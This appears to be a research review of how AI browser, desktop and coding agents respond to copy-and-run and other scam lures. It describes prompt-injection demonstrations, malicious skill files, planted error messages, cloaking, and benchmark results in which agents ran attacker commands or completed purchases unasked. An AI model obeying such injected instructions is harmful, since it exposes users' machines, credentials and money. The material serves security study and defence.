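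The closest experiment tested a much simpler action. For *Tricking Johnny into Granting Web Permissions* (2020), researchers recruited 120 students without expertise in information security from a private technology institute and divided them into three groups of 40, each with a different version of the experiment. They told the students it was a test of how fast people can click. During the game, the browser displayed a request for permission to use the camera, and the researchers measured how often the rapid clicking led participants to allow it.

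That design shows that researchers can study this kind of deception safely, but they can't use its results to estimate how often people fall for copy-and-run scams. A participant in the middle of a clicking game may approve a request before noticing it, while someone following a copy-and-run lure has to take several deliberate steps and has time to reconsider at each one.

Research on ordinary phishing is much more advanced, and includes a randomised trial by Ho, Mirian and colleagues with more than 19,500 employees. For ClickFix, the most promising source may be the simulated attacks that companies now run on their own staff. Beauceron Security sells simulations that record who clicks the link and who presses the copy button. With enough participants, these records could provide a firm estimate of how many people take those two steps, but not of how many would take the decisive step of running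 the command.

### Lures that hide from automated visitors

Some campaigns now try to show their lures only to people. In August 2026, Microsoft described one that targeted Mac users through more than 250 web addresses. At first, every visitor received the same page with the malicious command in its code, so a simple scanner could find the command without running the page.

The operators then placed a filter in front of the lure. The visitor's browser now receives a nearly empty page that collects details about the browser, the screen and the graphics hardware and sends them to the attackers' server. The server uses these details to check whether the visitor is a person on a real Mac. It also checks for signs of a virtual machine or software controlling the browser.

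Visitors who pass see a fake download page with GitHub-style branding and a false badge that vouches for the publisher. Simple crawlers, programs that visit pages automatically to index or scan them, get a blank page. In Microsoft's tests, more capable crawlers and sandboxes, as well as a Windows browser, got a harmless-looking decoy. One decoy imitated a freight company's site.

Other campaigns also use this practice, known as cloaking. In July 2026, the security company Field Effect found a lure that first checked whether the visitor was using Windows and was not a crawler. ErrTraffic also filters out automated browsers. Its installer has a setting that appears to turn this off, but Censys found that the script applies the filter regardless.

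Microsoft doesn't discuss AI agents in its account of the Mac campaign, so any conclusion about them is an inference. The filters are meant to keep out security researchers and their tools, but some agents look much like those tools. An agent that works on a virtual machine in a data centre, as ChatGPT agent does, would probably fail the hardware check and see a blank page or a decoy. Cloaking would therefore reduce the probability that the agent meets the lure, which is the first factor in the formula for harm given earlier.

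An agent that works in the user's own browser on the user's own Mac, by contrast, has the real hardware, screen and location that the filter checks for. It may still fail the filter if it controls the browser in a way that leaves traces a page can detect. A malicious command could also do the most damage in this setup, where cloaking may offer the least protection.

Cloaking could also make an agent unreliable at checking whether a site is safe. If a user asks a cloud-based agent to check a link, the agent may see the freight company's page and report nothing suspicious. The user could then open the same link on a Mac and see the lure. Microsoft warns that a harmless-looking response from one of these addresses doesn't mean the address is safe.

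Nobody has published data on how often agents encounter these lures in ordinary use. Many campaigns may not filter their visitors, and those that do can change their filters at any time, as the Mac campaign's operators did within several weeks.

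## What happened when agents were shown copy-and-run lures

Very few researchers have published a test that sends an agent straight to a copy-and-run lure to see whether it complies. Most of the evidence comes from short demonstrations by security researchers and from related attacks on coding agents, which write and run software for their users.

Part of the reason may be that these lures cross from the web into the operating system. Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) write in *RedTeamCUA* that existing tests of prompt injection either lack a realistic but controlled setting or ignore attacks that cross this boundary.

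### A desktop agent on a ClickFix page

The most direct test is a demonstration that Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, presented at a San Francisco workshop in May 2025. He gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a recent Anthropic model, control of a desktop computer with a terminal. The user only asked the agent to visit Rehberger's website, according to PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

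The page worked much like the ClickFix pages that target people. When the agent clicked a button, the page copied a command to the clipboard and displayed instructions. The agent followed them by opening the terminal, pasting the command and running it. The command was harmless, but a criminal could have used a malicious one.

Rehberger tried several versions of the lure and says nearly all of them worked. In one, the page showed the command as ordinary text and asked the agent to type it into the terminal. An agent can't type a command without reading it, so the agent's failure can't be explained only by its inability to see what was on the clipboard.

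Claude sometimes refused, but Rehberger says this was rare and almost stopped after he changed two pieces of text on the page. He suspects the original text had led Claude to treat the page as an ordinary human-verification check, which it is trained to hand over to the user. If he is right, at least some of the refusals came from that training, and Claude may not have recognised the scam.

Rehberger's post doesn't include the number of test runs, so "rarely" could mean one refusal in five attempts or one in fifty. Rehberger names only one model and provides no human baseline. He had also adapted the steps to the terminal on that computer and adjusted the text in response to refusals. The demonstration shows that an agent with a desktop can carry out a copy-and-run attack from start to finish, but not how often an agent would do so on a page that criminals had written for people.

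### Ordinary scams and hidden text in an AI browser

In August 2025, Guardio published three tests of Comet, an AI browser from Perplexity. Two used ordinary scams and one adapted ClickFix, but none asked the agent to run a command.

In the first test, Guardio used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Comet and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, the agent added the watch to the basket, filled in the address and card details saved in the browser, and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation. In others, it refused or asked the user to finish the checkout. The Hacker News wrote that the browser stopped only occasionally, but Guardio doesn't give counts or say which outcome was most common in its report.

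The same agent, given the same request and the same shop, could lose the user's card details on one run and protect them on the next. A single demonstration, such as a video of one successful attack, therefore can't show how often the attack works.

Guardio then posed as a Wells Fargo investment manager in an email sent from an address unrelated to the bank. The email linked to a real phishing page that had been active for several days. Comet listed the message as a task from the bank, opened the link without checking it, asked the user to log in, and helped fill in the form. The scam still depended on the user, but Guardio points out that the user never saw the sender's address and had reason to trust a page their own assistant had opened.

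The ClickFix adaptation, which Guardio calls PromptFix, began with a fake message from a doctor's office with a supposed link to blood test results. The user asked Comet to deal with the message, and the link led to a fake human check. A person would have seen only a harmless-looking checkbox, but Comet also read hidden text in the page's code. This text gave Comet a reason to complete the check itself, although Guardio says it should have stopped and asked the user to do it. Comet clicked a button, which downloaded a harmless file.

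PromptFix uses the same disguise as ClickFix, but it isn't a copy-and-run lure because the agent never pasted or ran a command. Guardio told The Hacker News that the attack also worked on ChatGPT's agent mode. In that case, the file landed in the agent's virtual environment rather than on the user's computer. Guardio gives no success rate for either product.

Comet remained vulnerable to at least some deception after these tests. Guardio reported in *AgenticBlabbering*, published in March 2026, that the browser fell for a phishing page the company had tuned to fool it.

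### Visible lures and hidden messages

To test the theory that agents inherit human weaknesses, researchers have to show an agent something that could also fool a person. The fake shop meets this condition because a hurried shopper could see the same page and make the same mistake. The hidden text in PromptFix doesn't, because people can't read it.

Guardio says its hidden text borrowed methods from human social engineering and appealed to the agent's drive to help its user. Persuasion may well have contributed to the result, but the agent might also have obeyed any clear instruction in the page's code, even without a persuasive story. Running the same fake check without the hidden text, and again with a bare instruction in its place, would have helped separate these explanations, but Guardio reports neither comparison.

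*AgentHijack* (2026) describes an attack in which part of an ordinary-looking image on a technical web page carries a signal that can lead a desktop agent to run a terminal command. A person looking at the image sees no instruction in it. Because the attack exploits the way a model processes images, it provides little evidence about whether the model shares human weaknesses.

Rehberger's page falls between these cases. A person could have read everything that influenced the agent, but Rehberger had adjusted the text to suit an agent. Guardio's fake shop and bank email are cleaner tests of whether agents inherit people's vulnerability to scams, because criminals already aim scams of that kind at people, though neither test involved a command.

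A visible lure can show that an agent and a person make the same mistake, but not that they make it for the same reason, and Wu and colleagues think the reasons differ. Visible lures can therefore only partly test whether agents inherit people's weakness for these scams, and text hidden from people can't test it at all.

### Copy-and-run instructions in OpenClaw add-ons

In early 2026, criminals began putting copy-and-run instructions in front of agents. They targeted OpenClaw, an AI agent that can use the files, browser and terminal on its user's computer. Users extend it with add-ons called skills, many of which come from a marketplace called ClawHub. A skill is often a text file with instructions for a particular job, though it can also include programs.

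Meller (2026), in *From magic to malware*, describes a Twitter skill that was the most downloaded skill on ClawHub when he found it. Its instructions began by listing another piece of software as a requirement. The installation links led to a page designed to make the agent run a command, which eventually installed an infostealer. Like a fake human check, the supposed requirement placed the command between the user and something they wanted.

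Hundreds of other skills were malicious. The security company Koi first found 341 among the 2,857 skills on ClawHub. By 16 February, according to Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), it had found 824, while the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The malicious share therefore fell from about 12% to about 8%. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, says that more than 300 of the skills in Koi's original report used a false requirement of this kind.

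ClawHub responded by scanning skills for malware, but some malicious skills still got through. In May 2026, Unit 42 found two new ones aimed at users of the trading site TradingView. Both sent the agent to a page with instructions to copy a command and paste it into a terminal, which installed an infostealer. ClawHub's automated check had passed one and given no verdict on the other. OpenClaw deleted both after Unit 42 reported them.

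### Whether the agent or the user ran the command

Reports on these skills often leave it unclear whether the user or the agent was supposed to run the command. Unit 42 says at one point that the skills wouldn't work until the user completed a required step, and at another that the agent had to run the command. The page explained how to open a terminal on a Mac, as it would for a person. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* describes several cases in which the instructions told users to copy and paste the command themselves.

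The best evidence comes from Trend Micro, a security company that examined 39 malicious skills. It found that OpenClaw's response depended on the model it was using. With Claude Opus 4.5, the agent recognised the trick and stopped. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it either installed the fake tool without telling the user or kept asking the user to install it. Trend Micro doesn't say how many times it tried each model, so we can't tell how often either one falls for the trick.

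The malware still needed a person's help after the agent installed it. A fake dialogue box asked for the user's password, and a later prompt requested permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager. Trend Micro notes that many users might already have given OpenClaw this permission. The attacker could therefore rely on the agent to run the command and the user to type the password.

In a harmless experiment, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill with a hidden back door and used false download figures to make it look popular. Developers in seven countries downloaded it, according to The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot*. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that people who used the skill saw a message in the command line telling them that O'Reilly had hacked them.

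PromptRiskDB's *Supply Chain Compromise via Poisoned Clawdbot Skill* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could also use the skill. Claude Code read the instructions and prepared to run the command, but asked the user first. The agent had already accepted the skill's instructions, so in that set-up the user's approval was the remaining safeguard.

An agent without a terminal can still help an attacker. Meller warns that it might describe a malicious requirement as a standard installation step and encourage its user to paste the command. Even if an agent's access to the command line is blocked, the user can still run the command on the agent's advice, and may be less suspicious of that advice than of a strange web page.

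The reports describe what the attackers wrote and what happened in researchers' tests, but they don't establish how many victims ran the command themselves and how many left it to the agent.

### Fake errors and setup steps for coding agents

Later tests with coding agents show more clearly what agents do on their own. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded software project running. The agent read the setup notes, installed the required software and met an error that the researchers had planted. It ran the command suggested in the error message as a routine fix. The command fetched further instructions from the internet and gave the simulated attacker control of the computer.

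This resembles the fake Word errors in early ClickFix emails, except that the agent carried out every step itself. The recommended command was less suspicious than the one in a typical ClickFix lure because it looked like a normal part of the project. The harmful instructions were stored elsewhere, so the agent didn't see them before they ran. A careful developer might have run it too. Hall and Engelbrecht give no success rate.

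Another attack puts the false fix in an error report. Developers use Sentry to collect crash reports from their software, and the security company Tenet found that outsiders could submit fake ones. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the open problems, the agent read the fake report and ran the attacker's command. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the attack succeeded in 85% of controlled tests on agents that included Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex.

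It is unclear what the 85% is a percentage of. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* gives the same figure and mentions more than 100 real-world targets, but neither article gives the number of runs or separate results for each agent. The developer had also asked the agent to act on the error reports. An agent that finds a command on an unrelated web page has less reason to think its user wants it run.

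The largest test is in Yang, Fu and colleagues' *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026). They took 471 real malicious commands and had six language models each write a harmless-looking skill around every command, producing 2,826 skills. Each skill presented its command as part of the work, such as a setup step the agent had to complete first. Yang and colleagues then gave the skills to two coding agents, Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code, and completed 5,629 runs.

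Gemini CLI followed the malicious instruction in about 96% of runs and Qwen Code in 72% to 74%. Which language model had written the skill made almost no difference. The type of harm mattered much more for Qwen Code, whose rate fell to 38.5% for commands meant to send data out of the computer, compared with 95.5% for Gemini CLI.

The agents openly recognised a safety problem in only 1.99% of all runs, or about 112. When an attack failed, the agent had usually overlooked the command or mentioned it without committing to run it. In 10.1% of the failed attacks on Qwen Code, the agent declined because the step had nothing to do with its task. A low attack success rate therefore wouldn't prove that an agent can spot scams, because it can avoid harm without noticing the deception.

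Yang and colleagues' figures include runs in which an agent only said it would run the command, as well as runs in which it tried to. Three language models judged the outcomes by majority vote, and the majority verdicts agreed well with human judgments. But on Qwen Code the three models agreed with one another no more often than chance would predict, and using only one could have shifted that agent's rate by more than 20 percentage points.

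The source of the instructions also limits the comparison with ClickFix. The user, or someone on the user's team, has chosen to install a skill, so an agent has good reason to follow it, but it doesn't have the same reason to trust a web page. The 96% therefore doesn't predict how often Gemini CLI would run the same command if it came from a fake human check.

The best evidence from outside the laboratory that agents act on such instructions involves no deceptive message. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a study of files that companies publish to help AI agents use their websites and software. Researchers scanned 6,214 web domains and found 120 files that pointed to software packages or web addresses nobody had registered. They registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages that contacted their server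 when a computer ran them.

A computer at a Fortune 500 company made contact within an hour, and a few dozen more responses followed. The packages recorded which programs had started each installation, and these records showed that coding agents were involved, including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. Unlike the reports on OpenClaw, this study traced installations on real company machines back to agents. It couldn't count the agents that read the same files and installed nothing, so it doesn't give a compliance rate either.

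## Which features of the lures work on agents

The demonstrations and coding-agent tests show that agents can follow harmful instructions, but not which part of a lure made them comply. Finding that out requires changing one feature of a page while keeping the rest the same. The AgentBait study of January 2026 comes closest to doing this, but its agents worked only in a browser and none of its pages asked them to run a command.

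### How the AgentBait study worked

Wu and colleagues tested five open-source frameworks that let a language model operate a browser: Browser Use, Skyvern-AI, Agent-E, SeeAct and LiteWebAgent. All five ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. That model is now old, so the study's success rates are a poor guide to today's agents. Its comparisons between kinds of lure are more useful, though they may not hold for newer models.

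Each test page combined one of five inducements with one of four harmful aims. The inducements were a trusted identity, urgency, social proof (a claim that many others have already complied), a reward, and what the team calls context integration, which presents the harmful step as part of the task. The aims were to make the agent grant an unnecessary permission, download an untrusted file, disclose personal details such as a phone number, or disclose sensitive records such as a bank card number.

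The team also varied how well the attack fitted what the agent already knew, using two measures. One, environment consistency, is 0 if the page's claim contradicts the agent's background information and 1 if it doesn't. For example, it is 0 if a page says that an account is frozen when the user has told the agent that the account is in good order.

Intention consistency compares the harmful action with the user's goal:

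- It is −1 if the action contradicts the goal, such as a download when the user only wanted to read reviews.
- It is 0 if the action seems to fit but goes too far, such as giving a bank card number to join a website.
- It is +1 if the goal calls for the action, such as downloading a syllabus to update course materials.

The two measures give six combinations. Wu and colleagues tested five and left out the sixth, in which a plausible page asks for something the user wanted, because nobody is being manipulated in that case. (They later built a defence module around the same two checks.)

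Five inducements, four aims and five combinations make 100 attacks. The team placed each one in five everyday settings (shopping, job applications, travel planning, surveys and email), which gave 500 tasks per framework. An attack counted as successful if the agent's log showed the target action, such as typing in the card number. For a download, clicking the link was enough, even if the agent never opened the file.

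### What the agents fell for

The attacks succeeded in 67.5% of runs on average, and the framework averages ranged from 62.6% to 72.0%. The inducements differed more.

| Inducement | Average success rate | Lowest framework | Highest framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting into the task | 76.0% | 73% (Browser Use) | 79% (LiteWebAgent) |
| Trusted identity | 75.8% | 68% (SeeAct) | 85% (Agent-E) |
| Reward | 69.8% | 54% (Browser Use) | 78% (Skyvern-AI) |
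| Social proof | 65.2% | 60% (Browser Use) | 73% (LiteWebAgent) |
| Urgency | 62.6% | 43% (Skyvern-AI) | 83% (Browser Use) |

Each framework's figure comes from 100 tasks, so a gap of a few points could be chance, but the 40-point gap for urgency is much too large for that. Urgency was the most successful inducement on Browser Use and the least successful on Skyvern-AI, even though both ran the same model. Most of the difference must therefore come from the software around the model, which determines what page content and instructions the model receives.

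This is some evidence against the idea that models inherit human weaknesses from human text. If GPT-4o had picked up people's sensitivity to deadlines, it should have shown it in both frameworks. The model may have this sensitivity and some frameworks may hide it, but even then a list of human weaknesses would poorly predict how a particular product behaves.

*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences between agents. The study tested six agents on three models from the same period as GPT-4o or slightly later. When a page contained one dark pattern, agents fell for it 41% of the time on average, and the agents best at their tasks were the most vulnerable. Most agents also became more susceptible when they could see an image of the page, which suggests that visual design can influence them as well as wording.

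In AgentBait, the success rate also varied with the attack's aim. Attacks succeeded in 80.9% of runs when they sought a permission, 72.0% when they sought personal details, 69.9% when they sought a malicious download and 56.4% when they sought sensitive records. The download is the closest of these to a copy-and-run lure, but it doesn't include running the file, and a file that nobody opens usually does no harm.

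Attack success depended much more on whether the harmful action seemed to fit the user's goal than on whether the agent had information contradicting the page's claim. When the action seemed to fit the goal, attacks succeeded in 75.2% of runs if the claim was impossible to check and in 72.4% if it contradicted what the agent already knew. When the action contradicted the goal, the rates were 55.4% and 53.4%. Giving the agent information that exposed the lie therefore lowered the success rate by only two or three points, and more than half of the attacks succeeded even when the action directly conflicted with the user's goal.

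### What removing or changing the bait did

These averages don't show how much the inducements contributed, because none of the 500 tasks included a page that made the same harmful request without an inducement. Wu and colleagues ran two smaller experiments, called ablations, that provide some of the missing evidence.

The first test removed every word that suggested authority, such as "official", "government" or "bank", from the pages that used a trusted identity. The lures' average success rate dropped by 14.3%, and the largest drop was 30.8%, on Agent-E. On one task, Agent-E had logged that it needed to comply with government rules. Without the authority words, it logged that personal information should not be disclosed.

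Words that suggest authority did affect these agents, but most of the attacks worked without them because something else on the page, or simply the request, was enough. Without those words, the success rate fell from 75.8% to about 61.5% if the 14.3% is in percentage points, or to about 65% if it is a proportion.

The second experiment measured this more directly. The user asked the agent to register for an online course, and the form ended with a harmful request. The researchers tried four versions of the page:

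- With no inducement, agents complied in 55.0% of runs.
- When the page presented the request as a step towards registering for that course, they complied in 78.4%.
- When it named a different course, they complied in 48.4%.
- When it said the step was optional, they complied in 65.0%.

Judging by the percentages, there were about 12 runs for each framework and version, or 60 per version. The rise from 55.0% to 78.4% is probably real, but with so few runs, the fall from 55.0% to 48.4% could easily be due to chance.

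The 55.0% rate, the most important figure for the question of inheritance, is about 70% of the rate with the matching inducement, so most of the agents' compliance needed no persuasion. This fits the view that agents tend to follow whatever instructions a page gives, and it weakens the claim that they fall for the same psychological tricks as people. In the optional version, agents still completed the step more than half the time even though the instructions allowed them to skip it, which supports the same view.

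An agent could have a strong tendency to finish forms and still respond to persuasion similarly to people. The matching inducement raised compliance but the mismatched one did not, so the agents were responding to what the words meant. The 55.0% compliance without an inducement also might not be unusually high. That page was still a registration form, which puts some pressure on whoever is filling it in, and people also complete forms out of habit. No one tested this form on people, so there is no human rate to compare it with.

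If an agent runs a command after seeing a fake human-verification check, it might have run the command without the check. To tell whether the disguise in a copy-and-run lure has any effect, researchers need to compare the lure's success rate with that of a plain version of the same request.

### Refusals, built-in warnings and real websites

Of the 824 attacks that failed in Wu and colleagues' tests, 597 (72.4%) failed because the agent explicitly refused. In the others, the agent ran out of time, got stuck on the page or tried to use the wrong element. Agents explicitly refused in only about a quarter of all 2,500 runs.

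Agents refused most often when the attack targeted sensitive records, and much less often when it targeted permissions or downloads. LiteWebAgent's reported refusal rates were 67.7% for sensitive records and 3.1% for permissions. It is unclear what these are percentages of, since attacks on sensitive records succeeded in 60% of LiteWebAgent's runs, but the contrast is large. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model's safety training works against obvious requests for private data but often fails against harmful actions that look like part of the task. A copy-and-run lure doesn't request private data, so that training may be less effective against it.

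Three of the frameworks gave the model cautionary instructions. Agent-E's told it to ask the user if a task was risky, SeeAct's allowed it to stop before a dangerous step, and LiteWebAgent's told it to stay within the task. These instructions did little good. On average, attacks succeeded most often against LiteWebAgent (72.0%) and least often against Skyvern-AI (62.6%), for which the researchers list no such safeguard. The frameworks differ in many other ways, so this doesn't mean that the instructions made things worse. An instruction to avoid danger only helps if the model can recognise danger on the page. Telling the model to stay within the task may not help either when the lure looks like part of the task.

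The results on the simple test pages might not hold on real websites, which are more cluttered, so the team copied pages from 26 real sites and added pop-ups to them, making 104 test pages. The attacks' success rate was 12.4% lower than on the simple pages. The team used only the two inducements and two aims that had worked best before, so this result doesn't represent all the attacks.

More agents failed because they went to the wrong site, chose the wrong button or crashed on unusual characters, not because they had become more careful. The attacks succeeded in more than 70% of the runs without such failures, much as before. A crash still protects the user from the scam, but this protection will disappear as agents get better at using websites.

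### The fake human check

The fake human check seems to rely on people's habits, an explanation given in both Netlas' *Inside ClickFix* (2026) and Splunk's *Beyond The Click*.

The fake check lowers a person's guard, but it may make an agent more cautious. Claude occasionally refused, and Embrace The Red suggests this may be because Claude was trained to hand such checks to the user. Claude usually complied, though, as did the AI browser that Guardio tested with a fake check containing hidden instructions. Nobody has published a comparison of the same request with and without the check, so whether it makes agents more or less likely to comply is untested.

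There is more evidence on fake error messages, which early ClickFix campaigns used as a disguise. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from AgentBait, rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and tested them on agents running on six models from 2026. The scams succeeded in 11% to 35% of runs, depending on the model. Nine of the sites relied on a fake warning from an operating system, browser or software company, and seven on an alarm or a page that seemed to lock the browser. None of these sites deceived an agent running on any of the six models.

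The models did worse on five sites that claimed the visitor's device was infected or broken, which deceived them in 7 of 30 runs. These numbers are small, and the sites prompted visitors to make payments, download files or take other actions in a browser, not to run a command. The results suggest that an alarming system message by itself is a weak lure for newer agents. The coding agent that ran a command from a planted error faced a different situation, because errors are normal when setting up software.

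### A trusted brand

Trusted names clearly influenced the older agents in AgentBait, where attacks succeeded less often without the authority words. Results from later studies are more mixed.

Boots compared messages that did and didn't claim authority, using 60 matched pairs in each of two tests. The claim made no difference. With or without it, the agent never accepted an unsupported fact in one test and always requested an action its user hadn't approved in the other. Rates of 0% and 100% can hide an effect, so these results neither confirm nor rule one out. They also come from a single small model.

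In ScamWorld, sites that posed as another brand deceived the six models in 12% to 25% of runs, no higher than the models' overall rates of 11% to 35%. The sites that deceived agents most often tended to look like ordinary shops or services with a plausible web address under their own name. A stolen brand may even help an agent detect the scam, because the agent can compare the name on the page with the address.

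The researchers also removed fake reviews, seals and staff pages from some sites and retested three of the models. The scams then deceived the agents 5 percentage points more often. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that these marks of trust helped the scammers. When Wu, Liu and colleagues asked agents directly whether a site was a scam, the agents often cited the same marks as evidence against the site.

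Agents don't always notice when a page's branding doesn't match its address. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi et al., 2026) tested whether seven models would enter login details on phishing pages for fictional companies. On some pages, the branding belonged to one company and the address to another. When the user had asked the agent to log in, Claude Sonnet 5 gave away information on 15.6% of these pages, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model, did so on 81.2%. When the agent was only sorting the user's email, the rates ranged from 0% to 43.8%. The test had no unbranded pages for comparison, so these results don't show whether the branding persuaded the agents.

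A small study suggests that people and agents may respond differently to the same tactics. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026), twelve participants looked at screenshots or listened to recordings of scams and said whether they would respond. They said yes to 13.3% of the scams that relied on authority and 40% of those that relied on greed. In AgentBait, agents fell for lures that used a trusted identity slightly more often than those that offered a reward. With only twelve participants and one scenario for each tactic, the study of people is far too small to establish whether the two groups differ.

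There is good evidence that trusted names affected agents running GPT-4o, but no clear evidence that they still make scams more effective against newer models.

### Urgency

Scammers use deadlines to stop people from thinking. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of dark patterns and web agents, describes countdown timers and limited offers as ways to exploit scarcity and the fear of loss.

AgentBait gives little support for a general effect of urgency on agents. Urgency had the lowest average success rate of the five inducements and by far the widest spread. The researchers did not test the same pages without the urgency, so even the 83% success rate on Browser Use might have little to do with it.

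Ahmed and colleagues compared urgent requests with neutral ones. In one part of their test, the user told the agent to log in at a phishing address, and either asked plainly or said that it was very urgent. Urgency lowered the rate at which six of the seven models gave away information. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 44.3% to 25.0%. The rate rose only for Llama-3.1-8B, from 76.6% to 87.5%. The models still completed nearly all the genuine logins when the request was urgent, so they hadn't simply become unwilling to act.

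One possible reason is that models have learned to treat urgency as a warning because it is such a well-known sign of phishing. But the pressure in this test came from the user, whereas in a copy-and-run lure it comes from the page. In the email-sorting part of the test, where the phishing message was also urgent, the leak rate fell for four models, rose for two and stayed the same for one.

In the persuasion experiments described earlier, scarcity made chatbots more compliant, so urgency can work on language models in some settings. The evidence conflicts for agents that encounter urgency on a web page. There is little support for the idea that it makes them careless, as it is thought to do to people, and the results for direct logins contradict that idea.

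### Fitting into the task

Here there is much better evidence that a feature of the lures aimed at people also works on agents.

In AgentBait, this inducement had nearly the same success rate on every framework, from 73% to 79%. In the course-registration test, a matching explanation raised compliance, but one about a different course did not. In prompt-injection research, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that making an injected instruction refer to the user's task raised its average success rate from 3.3% to 18.6% on one task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on another.

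That experiment used only the two tasks on which agents had been most vulnerable. The effect was large for several models but almost absent for GPT-5, whose rate rose from 2.9% to 5.7% on the first task and stayed at zero on the second. A more capable model may be better at telling what a task requires.

ScamWorld suggests a possible reason the effect persists in newer models. Agents sometimes voiced a concern about a site but went ahead anyway, and in 317 of 354 such cases they gave the user's request as the reason. For instance, some treated a spending limit as permission to pay an unexpected fee. In other runs, agents read the same kind of request as a limit and stopped. The agents' stated reasons may not be the real causes.

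There is fairly strong evidence that agents are more likely to take a harmful step when it seems to be part of their task. They may have inherited this weakness from humans, but their focus on finishing tasks could also explain it. No one has measured the effect for a copy-and-run lure on a web page. An agent asked to read an article might notice that it shouldn't need to open a terminal, whereas a coding agent setting up a project would normally use one.

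### Hidden clipboard content

Like people, agents may paste a command they haven't seen, but no published test has measured whether hiding the command makes them more likely to run it.

The closest evidence is a case study by Jones and colleagues, which tested a different trick. They asked OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent, to enter a blog and summarise the latest post. The page's only visible button, for entering the blog, was lined up with a hidden form that made a simulated payment on another site. Operator clicked the button without checking what it did, and the payment went through. A person would probably have done the same, because nothing visible on the page indicated a payment.

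This shows that an agent can be tricked into an action whose effect is hidden, but not that hiding matters for copy-and-run lures. It often may not, since the agent in the Embrace The Red demonstration also ran a command in plain view, and the coding agents described earlier ran commands they had read.

Hiding the command might still make a difference for a more careful agent that would refuse a command it recognised as malicious. Unlike most people, such an agent can read the page's code, where it may find the command, and can examine the text after pasting it and before running it. Whether agents do this without being told to is also untested.

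### An unfamiliar system tool

Microsoft says the Windows Run box helps attackers because few people know the tool. That explanation can't apply to agents in the same form, because language models have learned from large amounts of technical writing and many agents use a terminal in their normal work. Agents are more like the developers who followed fake installation guides for AI coding tools. If the tool helps deceive an agent, it is probably because the agent is familiar with it.

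No study has compared the same lure with different system tools, and neither AgentBait nor ScamWorld let its agents leave the browser. The nearest case in ScamWorld is a site that offers a test version of the chat program Discord. After the agent clicks to download it, a fake Windows message asks the user to turn off virus protection before installing. Across the 18 sites built around false alarms and malicious downloads, including this one, the six models went ahead in about 8% of runs.

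ScamWorld's figure is far below AgentBait's 69.9% for malicious downloads, but the two measure different things. AgentBait counted a click on the download link as a successful attack, whereas ScamWorld always gave the agent a visible sign of fraud before the final step. The models, pages and software also differed. The lower figure suggests that newer agents often stop when a download comes with a suspicious request. It doesn't show how they would respond if a page sent them to a terminal, which they may have good reason to use.

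## Whether agents are fooled more often than people

No published test appears to have tried the same copy-and-run lure on both people and agents. The closest matched comparisons come from three late-2025 studies of dark patterns, which gave people and agents the same tasks on the same pages. One found that agents fell for the designs about twice as often as people, and the other two did not find this.

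### People and agents on the same pages

*DECEPTICON* found the widest gap between agents and people. It used 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on archived copies of real ones. Each task contained a dark pattern, such as a pre-ticked premium shipping option, and visitors could avoid it and still finish the task. The study recruited 200 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and gave them the same instructions and controls as the agents, without mentioning dark patterns. Over 1,600 completed tasks, the dark patterns steered people in 31.0% of cases on the generated sites and 33.4% on the real ones.

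The paper's summary gives the agents' figure as over 70%, but that is true of only some of them. On the generated sites, the six agents ranged from 59.6% (OpenAI's o3 model in the Browser Use framework) to 78.5% (GPT-4o), and four were above 70%. On the real sites, they ranged from 55.0% to 71.4%, and only GPT-4o was above 70%. Even the best agent did much worse than the average person. When the researchers removed the dark patterns from the generated sites, the agents finished nearly every task and never took the unwanted action, so the dark patterns must have caused the failures.

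In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) found that agents and people fell for dark patterns at almost the same rate. People fell for 32.5% of them, and the five agents fell for between 31.7% and 37.6%. The researchers used a browser extension to insert the dark patterns into 55 live websites, including Amazon and Starbucks, and wrote 313 tasks for those sites. The 29 human participants had a median age of 25, shopped online at least once a week and believed they were taking part in a shopping study. Of these, 25 said afterwards that they thought the dark patterns belonged to the websites.

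That difference was not statistically significant. If people and each agent made about 300 attempts, as the number of tasks suggests, the margin of error on the difference between people and any one agent is 7 or 8 percentage points. So Guo and colleagues could have missed a small gap, but probably not one as large as the gap in *DECEPTICON*.

In an experiment by Tang and colleagues, some agents were fooled more often than people and others less often. They built 16 mock websites, each with one dark pattern, and tested six agents and 22 people. People working alone fell for the patterns an average of about 28% of the time across the 16 tasks. Browser Use agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash each fell for six of the 16 (about 38%). OpenAI's Operator fell for none. It avoided 11 and stopped to ask the user about the other five. These results are rough because the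 paper reports only one outcome for each agent on each task, and only about 11 people attempted each task alone.

| | *DECEPTICON* | Guo and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 200, recruited online | 29, mostly young and well educated | 22, tested over video calls |
| Websites | Generated sites and archived real ones | Live sites with inserted patterns | Mock sites |
| People who fell for the design | 31.0% (generated), 33.4% (real) | 32.5% | About 28% |
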